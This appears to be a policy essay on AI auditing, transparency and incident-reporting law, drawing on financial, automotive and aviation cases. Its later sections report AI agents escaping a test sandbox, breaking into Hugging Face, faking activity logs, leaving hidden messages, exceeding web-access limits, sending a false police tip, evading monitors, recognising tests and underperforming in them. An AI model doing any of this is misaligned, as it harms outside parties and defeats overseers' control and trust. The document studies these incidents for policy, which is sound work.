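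Auditors would also need public accreditation and independence from their clients. Her model is the EU's "notified bodies", which certify products such as medical devices. Under the AI Act, a notified body's staff may not help design or sell the systems they assess, and the body may not do consulting that would compromise its judgment. On the client's side, a board committee or similar group would hear the auditor's concerns, as audit committees do in accounting, and help engineers, lawyers and managers understand one another.

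TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body that certified breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse, which had used cheap industrial silicone. A patient argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reading the manufacturer's invoices. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that EU rules did not generally require notified bodies to read business records, test implants or visit unannounced, and it left the question of damages to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

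The same could happen to an AI auditor that relies on the developer's own test results. Langenbucher's reforms would help with dishonest clients and lazy auditors. But although the hypothetical company's board would hear the auditor's concerns and the public might see a poor score, the company could still release the model. The AI Act requires outside certification in only a few cases, mainly for some systems that identify or categorize people from their faces or bodies. Langenbucher points out that where certification is optional, a company can avoid a strict gatekeeper by not hiring one.

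### Accounts, releases and harm that cannot be undone

A financial auditor checks a company's description of itself against invoices, bank statements and long-established rules. If the accounts honestly show that the company is nearly bankrupt, the auditor can approve them with a warning. An AI auditor who only checks a transparency report does much the same job, so the record of financial auditing is a fair guide to how well such checks will work.

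An auditor who says that a model is too dangerous to release has to estimate a future risk, which is closer to the work of a rating agency. Agencies had long records of how often ordinary borrowers failed to pay, and they still misjudged newer securities whose risks they understood less well. AI evaluators have hardly any record of catastrophes to learn from. Their results are also harder to check than those of Gujarat's engineers, who could repeat a reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. A second team of AI testers may break safeguards that held for the first team simply because it tries a different attack.

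Auditors also examine a company's accounts every year. If a company invents profits one year, it later has to explain why the cash never arrived, so an auditor who missed the fraud often gets another chance to find it. Once a developer has released a model for download, it cannot recall the model, whatever a later audit finds. The comparison with accounting holds better for a model that stays on the developer's computers, and better still for the developer's routine security and testing, which an auditor can inspect repeatedly.

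Cheated investors can also recover some of their money. The largest settlement that Partnoy mentions, by the company Cendant, was $3.5 billion. No payment would bring back people who died in an attack. The financial system can tolerate gatekeepers who miss an occasional large fraud because the losses are mostly financial, but for a model that could cause mass deaths, one wrong approval may matter more than years of good audits.

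### How to find out whether AI auditors would do better

An AI auditor might approve a dangerous model because it missed the danger, or because it found the danger and kept quiet to please the client. A trial could separate these two reasons. Researchers would copy models and secretly add faults, such as a safeguard that fails when a user rephrases a request in a certain way. In half the cases, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. In the other half, officials would assign one, pay a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The same audit firms would work under both arrangements without knowing which faults were planted.

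If firms reported 70% of the faults when the developer chose the firm and 90% when officials did, the difference would come from the firms' incentives. Detecting it by the usual statistical standards would take about 62 examinations in each group. Ten firms could do about a dozen each, although the trial would need more if results varied widely between firms. The trial would not have to wait for real releases, and nobody outside it would use the faulty models.

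If the firms missed half the faults under both arrangements, the problem would be the tests, and neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the Gujarat reform would do much to fix it. Even good results would apply only to the kinds of fault that researchers had thought to plant.

The trial should also record what developers did with the reports. If they fixed most of the faults, honest auditing might be enough in many cases, but if they ignored the reports, better auditors alone would not help.

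## Developers who hide the danger and developers who do not know of it

A developer can find a danger, report it truthfully, and still release the product. But in many harmful releases, a filing would have contained no warning, because the developer lied, did not look for dangers, or looked and found none.

Harmful releases fall into four groups. In a malicious release, the product is meant to cause harm. In a concealed release, the developer wants to sell an ordinary product but hides a known danger or breach of the law. In a careless release, the developer does not know of the danger but would have found it with ordinary checks. The harm is honestly unforeseen if the developer made those checks and still missed the danger.

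| Kind of release | What the developer knows | What a filing can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The product will do harm | Almost nothing, because the author does not file | Password-stealing programs |
| Concealed | The product is dangerous or illegal | A false statement that someone may later disprove | Volkswagen's diesel cars |
| Careless | Nothing, for want of an ordinary check | The missing check, if the form asks about it | CrowdStrike's 2024 update |
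| Honestly unforeseen | Nothing, despite ordinary checks | That the tests found nothing | Some AI incidents |

Real cases do not always fit a single category, because different people in a company know different things, and a check that nobody had thought of last year may be routine now.

### Software written to do harm

A disclosure rule works only if regulators can identify and locate the developer, and the developer has something to lose by not complying. Someone who writes a program to steal bank passwords hides their name and address. Filing truthfully would mean confessing to a crime, and a fine for not filing adds little to the prison sentence they already risk for the theft.

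App stores stop some of this software because they can refuse it. Apple examines every app before it appears in the App Store, which amounts to a private approval rule. Apple reported reviewing more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejecting more than 1.9 million, including 43,000 with hidden or undocumented features. Google said that in the same year it blocked 2.36 million rule-breaking apps from its Play store and banned 158,000 developer accounts. Many of the rejected apps crashed, copied other apps or collected too much personal data, but were not malware. Neither company can count the malicious apps its reviewers missed, so these figures do not show what share of malware the reviews catch.

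In 2015 programmers in China used a tampered copy of Apple's development tools, which secretly added code to the apps they built. Apple's reviewers approved the apps, and 128 million customers were affected, according to company emails that emerged in a 2021 trial. The programmers did not know about the added code, so even honest filings would not have revealed it. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky found apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores that searched people's photos for the keys to their cryptocurrency. Android users had downloaded the infected apps more than 242,000 times.

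Google also says it found over 50 times more malware in apps from elsewhere on the internet than in apps from its own store. The comparison serves Google's commercial interest in keeping people in its store, but it is plausible that the other sources have more malware, because many of them accept any developer.

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Almost anyone can publish a package within minutes, and the registry removes it if somebody finds it harmful. Sonatype, which sells protection against such packages, counted more than 512,000 malicious ones in the year to autumn 2024. In September 2025 an attacker stole a programmer's login and published harmful versions of 18 npm packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. Other people spotted the attack,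 and the harmful versions were removed after about two hours.

Taking down a malicious package does not help people who have already installed it. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, an AI model under test published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it.

A patient attacker can also earn the trust that reviewers rely on. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that his logins were taking half a second too long and discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. A volunteer who had worked on the tool for about two years had hidden it there. Until then, the volunteer's record would have looked excellent in any disclosure filing.

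Criminal law can punish malware developers and disrupt their work, if police can reach them. Over two months in 2025, Microsoft found Lumma, a program that steals passwords, on more than 394,000 Windows computers. Microsoft and law enforcement agencies then seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains that Lumma depended on. Researchers saw Lumma's operators back at work within weeks. Its main developer appears to live in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts.

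In AI, people often publish dangerous versions of a model openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have retrained thousands of downloadable text models to disable their safeguards. Many of these publishers mean no harm and are only tired of models that refuse reasonable requests. They usually label the models accurately because users are looking for models without safeguards. Those labels also help criminals find the right model. Few of these publishers have revenue near $500 million, so the heavier duties in SB 53 would not reach most of them.

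### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen applied for approval of its diesel cars without disclosing software that lowered their emissions during tests, and it sold the cars for about seven years. In the United States, a carmaker may not sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets pollution limits. This is an approval rule, but the EPA relied heavily on what companies told it. Carmakers ran the emissions tests themselves, and the EPA repeated only a minority of them.

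In its application for a certificate, the company had to list every "auxiliary emission control device", which is any part or program that adjusts the pollution controls in response to conditions it senses, such as speed or temperature. The company also had to explain why each one was not a "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

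Volkswagen did not disclose software that weakened its cars' pollution controls on the road. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect whether a car was undergoing an official test. The controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's first notice, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

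The exposure began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure how clean American diesel cars were outside the laboratory. Neither group was looking for fraud. In 2013 the engineers put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

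The council published the results in May 2014, and Volkswagen went on selling the cars for another 16 months. It blamed technical problems and offered a recall, but California's engineers found that the recall made little difference. The EPA and California then told the company that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the truth on 3 September 2015. Outsiders had uncovered the discrepancy, but Volkswagen confessed because regulators could refuse to approve its next models, a power that SB 53 does not give California over AI developers.

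In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of it to buy back cars and compensate their owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent an engineer to prison for 40 months and a manager for seven years, and a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers in 2025. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the extra pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

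Even penalties this large don't deter people who think they are very unlikely to be caught. Suppose proper equipment would have cost an extra $500 per car, or $241 million for the 482,000 American cars. A manager who saw a 1% chance of discovery would have expected the fraud to cost $190 million, which is 1% of the $19 billion the company later agreed to pay, and would have kept the software because it was cheaper than the equipment. At a 2% chance, the expected cost of the fraud would have been $380 million, more than the cost of the equipment.

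Hiding a danger also gets harder when outsiders can measure it without the company's help. The engineers in West Virginia needed only a car and their own equipment. Researchers can similarly question a public AI model as much as they like, unless the developer closes their accounts. But both kinds of test start only after the product is released. Before then, if an AI developer left a failed test out of its transparency report, the people most likely to expose the omission would be its own employees or an outside evaluator with access to the records.

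### Boeing and the software that changed after the regulator had seen it

Boeing's 737 Max is hard to classify as a case of either concealment or carelessness. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail's horizontal surface to push the nose down without any action by the pilot.

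At first MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. This version relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft, and another had to approve its training requirements. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed it. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the training group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS operated only at high speed.

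That November, Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed too. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Under a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group about the change. But a jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, after his lawyers argued that the company's engineers had not kept him properly informed. The engineers knew what MCAS did and Forkner dealt with the officials who decided on training, but the correction never got from the engineers to those officials.

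The FAA might have found the change through its technical review, but it had handed most of that work to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated about 90 percent of the plans for certifying the 737 Max, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The safety assessment the FAA's engineers had received still described the weaker version of MCAS.

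In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 Max crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor set off MCAS, and 189 people died. The FAA warned pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping, but did not name MCAS. In December its staff estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed in the same way and killed 157 people. In the months before this second crash, the FAA had the information and the power to ground the aircraft, so a lack of disclosure better explains the first.

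The 2021 agreement cost Boeing $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, but most of the money was compensation to airlines. In 2020, Congress had passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the crew. It also tightened supervision of the employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf.

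AI developers change their products later and more often than aircraft makers do. An assessment may describe a model as it was in March, but the company may retrain it or give it new tools before releasing it in May. SB 53 requires another transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer initially decides whether a change is substantial. The person who summarizes the risks for publication may know as little about a late change as Boeing's pilots did when they first asked to shorten the manual. A company could reduce this danger by requiring the engineers responsible for each change to confirm, just before release, that the published description is still correct.

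### Signed statements and reporting deadlines for ordinary software

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike found in its review that the update made the program look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. The company had not caught the mismatch in testing, and had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

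CrowdStrike did not know the update was dangerous, so it would probably have given a reassuring answer to a general question about the risks. A specific question on a form, such as whether the company sent out every kind of update in stages, might have worked better. The honest answer would have been no, and a large customer could then have insisted on a change.

The US government tried questions of this kind on its own suppliers. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The government responded in 2022 by telling agencies to obtain a signed statement, called an attestation, from software producers that they followed certain secure practices. In March 2024 it issued a standard form for producers to confirm, among other things, that they protected the computers they built their software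 on and checked the software for known weaknesses. If a producer could not provide an attestation, the agency had to seek an extension from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

The government usually accepted a company's signed attestation without inspecting anything. A false attestation could lead to prosecution, which gave managers a reason to check before signing. But SolarWinds' managers did not know that spies were inside their systems, and a company can truthfully attest to good practices on the day someone breaks in.

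The requirement ended on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real security. Vought left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's components.

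Vought's memo gives no figures for the cost of signing or for the form's effect on security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes the burden and says that almost any organization with a mature security programme could meet the underlying standards. The group's main complaint was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. A former Biden administration official told CyberScoop, in *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, that the withdrawal was the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity. If Lipner is right, the form was only a small burden for companies with good security, though their customers also learned little from it. It would have been most useful when a careless company could not honestly sign it.

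Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report weaknesses in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and serious incidents that affect the products' security. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a weakness is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notice. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also tell affected users.

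These duties cover products that were already on sale. They mostly exclude software used only as an online service and free open-source software that nobody makes money from. Larger companies that break them risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Telling users quickly after a first attack can prevent a second victim. But each deadline starts when the maker becomes aware of the problem, so a company that never looks for problems has nothing to report. The Act will address this from 11 December 2027 by requiring makers to test their products regularly, fix weaknesses and sell nothing with a known weakness that attackers could exploit. Authorities will be able to order a recall. Makers will assess most products themselves, but some sensitive ones will need an outside examiner.

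Some AI cases also fall between carelessness and surprise, such as the one described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed the problem in a risk report in August 2026, but only after contractors had used the model without those filters for eleven months.

### What Anthropic found late

A developer can also be unaware of what its models have already done. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its Claude models had overstepped during tests and internal use. The models had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and bypassed limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and did not name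 the organizations, partly because they had asked it not to.

In the case with the clearest timeline, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, but they called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police it was about to publish a report on this and other unintended behaviour.

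The police were called 81 days after the false tip, but no one at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 of those days. A stricter reporting deadline could therefore have shortened only the last nine. The tip would not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53 anyway, because it did not kill or injure anyone or involve a catastrophic risk. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

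It is debatable whether anyone should have foreseen the tip. Anthropic had told the model to try example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It barred the model from logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. A court might think a careful company would have used copies of the pages. Anthropic has since moved some of its tests offline, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Engadget also reports that Anthropic began reviewing its records in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led Anthropic to look for problems it did not know it had.

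That review found worse cases. Anthropic reported on 30 July that three models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, the earliest of them in April. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August, while preparing records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released the finished model months before it found the incident, so even an honest transparency report for that release could not have mentioned it.

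The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. Few regulators could run such a search themselves, and the result suggests that the four incidents were rare. But Claude is one of the company's own models, and it might have missed the same kinds of problems as the models it was checking.

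Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task. It also regretted relying so much on the models' own account, which it attributed to wanting to publish quickly. This case shows the value of SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, because without it a company would have reason to keep quiet until it was certain.

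All of this happened after extensive testing. The company concluded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Those checks had never included a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Monitoring might have stopped more. The company found that its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. The filters that keep customers from using one of its released models for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the company does not run them during security tests. By contrast, a monitor that reviews records afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. When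 researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

A transparency report usually relies on tests, so its value depends on how well they predict what a model will do in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for a useful test. The sample must be large enough to detect a difference that matters. The test inputs must resemble those the model will receive after release. Good results must also hold for examples outside the test, since the model may otherwise have just learned to pass it.

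The sample size is the easiest to calculate. If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance that a tester sees no case in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

If a tester finds no dangerous responses in a sample of 100,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 3,000 dangerous responses daily. To rule out rates above one in 100 million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 million conversations with no dangerous responses.

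The best evidence on how closely tests resemble real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and replaced its last answer with one from a new model. They used how often the new model misbehaved to predict its behavior after release, then compared the prediction with what it did in real conversations. The work covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

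When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of the categories. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%, barely better than chance. Developers have commonly reported tests of the older kind to the public.

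The new method was much weaker at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat the simple guess that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories. In the worst case, it predicted that the model would cheat in a particular way in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of this error on differences between their simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce.

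Their sample also consisted of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out business customers and programmers' tools. It is good evidence of how often a model will mislead an ordinary user, but much weaker evidence about a patient criminal, who chooses requests deliberately and may find within an hour a weakness that appears once in a billion normal conversations.

A model may also recognize a test and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's cars did, although nobody programmed the model to do so. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test far less often when the conversations were real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some models in experiments have performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which could hide a dangerous ability. The report describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and the real world. In one medical study, models with strong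 scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Developers could make their filings more useful by publishing predictions. A developer might predict in a transparency report that a model will deceive users in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, then give the actual rate in a later report. If its predictions were repeatedly wrong by a factor of 20, readers would trust its next one less. Outsiders could also make rough forecasts, since the OpenAI method still worked, though less well, with conversations that anyone can download.

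### Why a downloadable model cannot be recalled

When tests miss a danger, the harm depends on how quickly someone can stop the product. Regulators grounded all 387 of the 737 Max aircraft in service within days of the second crash. Volkswagen could find its customers through car registrations and had to buy back or repair at least 85% of the affected cars with smaller engines in the United States. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can act even faster. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything.

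A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable computers without contacting the developer. Downloaded copies still work even if a website deletes its copy or the developer withdraws the licence. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted the weights online about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

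A developer also loses track of how people use a model once they download it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that nobody can monitor all uses of a downloaded model from one place. Developers can hide identifying marks in a model or its output to help trace copies, but these marks are harder to preserve when users can change the model. Developers can also look for similar abuse on their own services or inspect altered versions that people post publicly. They cannot see private copies, so a duty to report incidents may produce little information about a downloadable model, even if its developer is honest and attentive.

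Users can also remove safeguards. Anyone who controls the computer can easily switch off a filter that runs beside the model, and further training can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. If a developer tests a downloadable model only with its safeguards in place, the transparency report therefore describes only the version the developer released. A useful report would also cover what the model can do after a skilled person has tried to remove them.

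The same openness lets researchers study a model without the developer's permission, as the engineers in West Virginia studied the cars. They may find a hidden danger sooner than they would in a closed model. Careful users can then stop using the model or fix their own copies, but people who want the dangerous version will keep it.

A developer could offer a model as a service for several months before letting anyone download it. The delay would help only if the company found the danger in that time. Anthropic took 72 days to discover a false murder tip and about seven months to discover the January break-in. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face in August 2026, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. At that rate, a model would be downloaded about 7 million times before its developer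 found a danger that took 72 days to discover.

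## What AI disclosure laws did in 2026

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the European documentation duties for sixteen. No official is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model's release under either law. SB 53 gives no one the power to do so, so any effect it has on releases must come from developers who changed their plans because they had to publish something.

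Most of the evidence so far concerns OpenAI. A watchdog twice accused it of breaking its own safety framework, its models broke into another company's systems during a test, and California sued. No court has ruled on any of this.

### Two allegations about OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, made its first accusation in February, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had written in the model's system card that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable and chose the rating as a precaution. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous abilities, not to release a model rated High without safeguards.

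According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project argued that the rating should also have triggered special protections meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. If it had not, it may have broken both SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their frameworks and its ban on misleading statements about whether they do, because OpenAI had written in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

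OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, OpenAI had said the extra protections were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the episode as evading the rules, and as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a launch.

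OpenAI wrote the text that both sides were arguing about, then interpreted it in a document published with the model. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. No court has decided whether to read a safety framework that way, and until one does, a developer takes less risk by making an ambiguous promise than a clear one.

Vague risk thresholds were common when SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the major developers' frameworks, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

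In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it one of three risk tiers in each category. The tier determines which protections the company must apply.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring this promise. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, but he added that a company then has to follow them.

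OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had published its tests and given Astra its highest danger rating, "critical". It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

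OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its reports. In that case, it would have to show that the reports adequately summarized its assessments, as the Act requires. If it never assigned them, it probably broke a promise that the Act makes binding. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but the Attorney General could find out with a subpoena. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if he counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if he counted every missing tier.

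Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and by early December he had announced no case under SB 53 over either allegation. All four models were on the market by then. OpenAI had publicly said Astra could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, and SB 53 allowed the company to release the model as long as the company followed its framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting threshold

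AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find the test's answers. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement on 21 July.

SB 53 requires incident reports about both internal use and released models, but only for four kinds of event. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared these four kinds with what was then known about the break-in.

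| Reportable incident | Further condition | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, no known injury |
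| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the last category could apply, and a developer must report such an event only if it meets every part of the definition. The first part is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. METR's investigation, published in late August, found evidence of concealment. According to a summary by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

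The exception for tests is also disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it as excluding only tests designed to make the model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Their narrower reading fits the Act's wording better.

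Arnold and Llerena consider the last part, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. After saying this publicly, OpenAI will find it awkward to argue that the break-in showed no material increase in risk.

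California's officials nevertheless accepted that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office added that the Act was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The agency's view does not bind a court, and Snow gave it before METR published its evidence about the faked logs.

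Arnold and Llerena think the definition puts the report and the investigation in the wrong order. A report is supposed to give the state a reason to investigate, but nobody can judge whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows greater risk, without a detailed investigation. Even when an incident is reportable, the report needs little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt.

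An earlier report might have mattered. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters has since linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, which SB 53 did not cover either. If OpenAI had been required to report these events, officials could have asked how it was containing its models while there was still time to improve the containment, although they could not have used SB 53 to require improvements.

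Most of what the state knows comes from documents that OpenAI chose to publish and investigators it chose to admit. Those investigators agreed to cover only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

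The public does not know how many incidents developers reported. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year starting on 1 January 2027, according to a legislative analysis of the bill.

### A report to Brussels and a request for stricter rules

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI developers. Developers that offer the largest models in the EU must report "serious incidents", wherever they are based. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if nobody is injured. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

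The same event therefore led to a report to the European Commission, while California's officials said they were not entitled to one. The report came too late to prevent the attack, and the Commission could not fine a developer until 2 August. There is no public sign that the Commission has restricted any OpenAI model in response.

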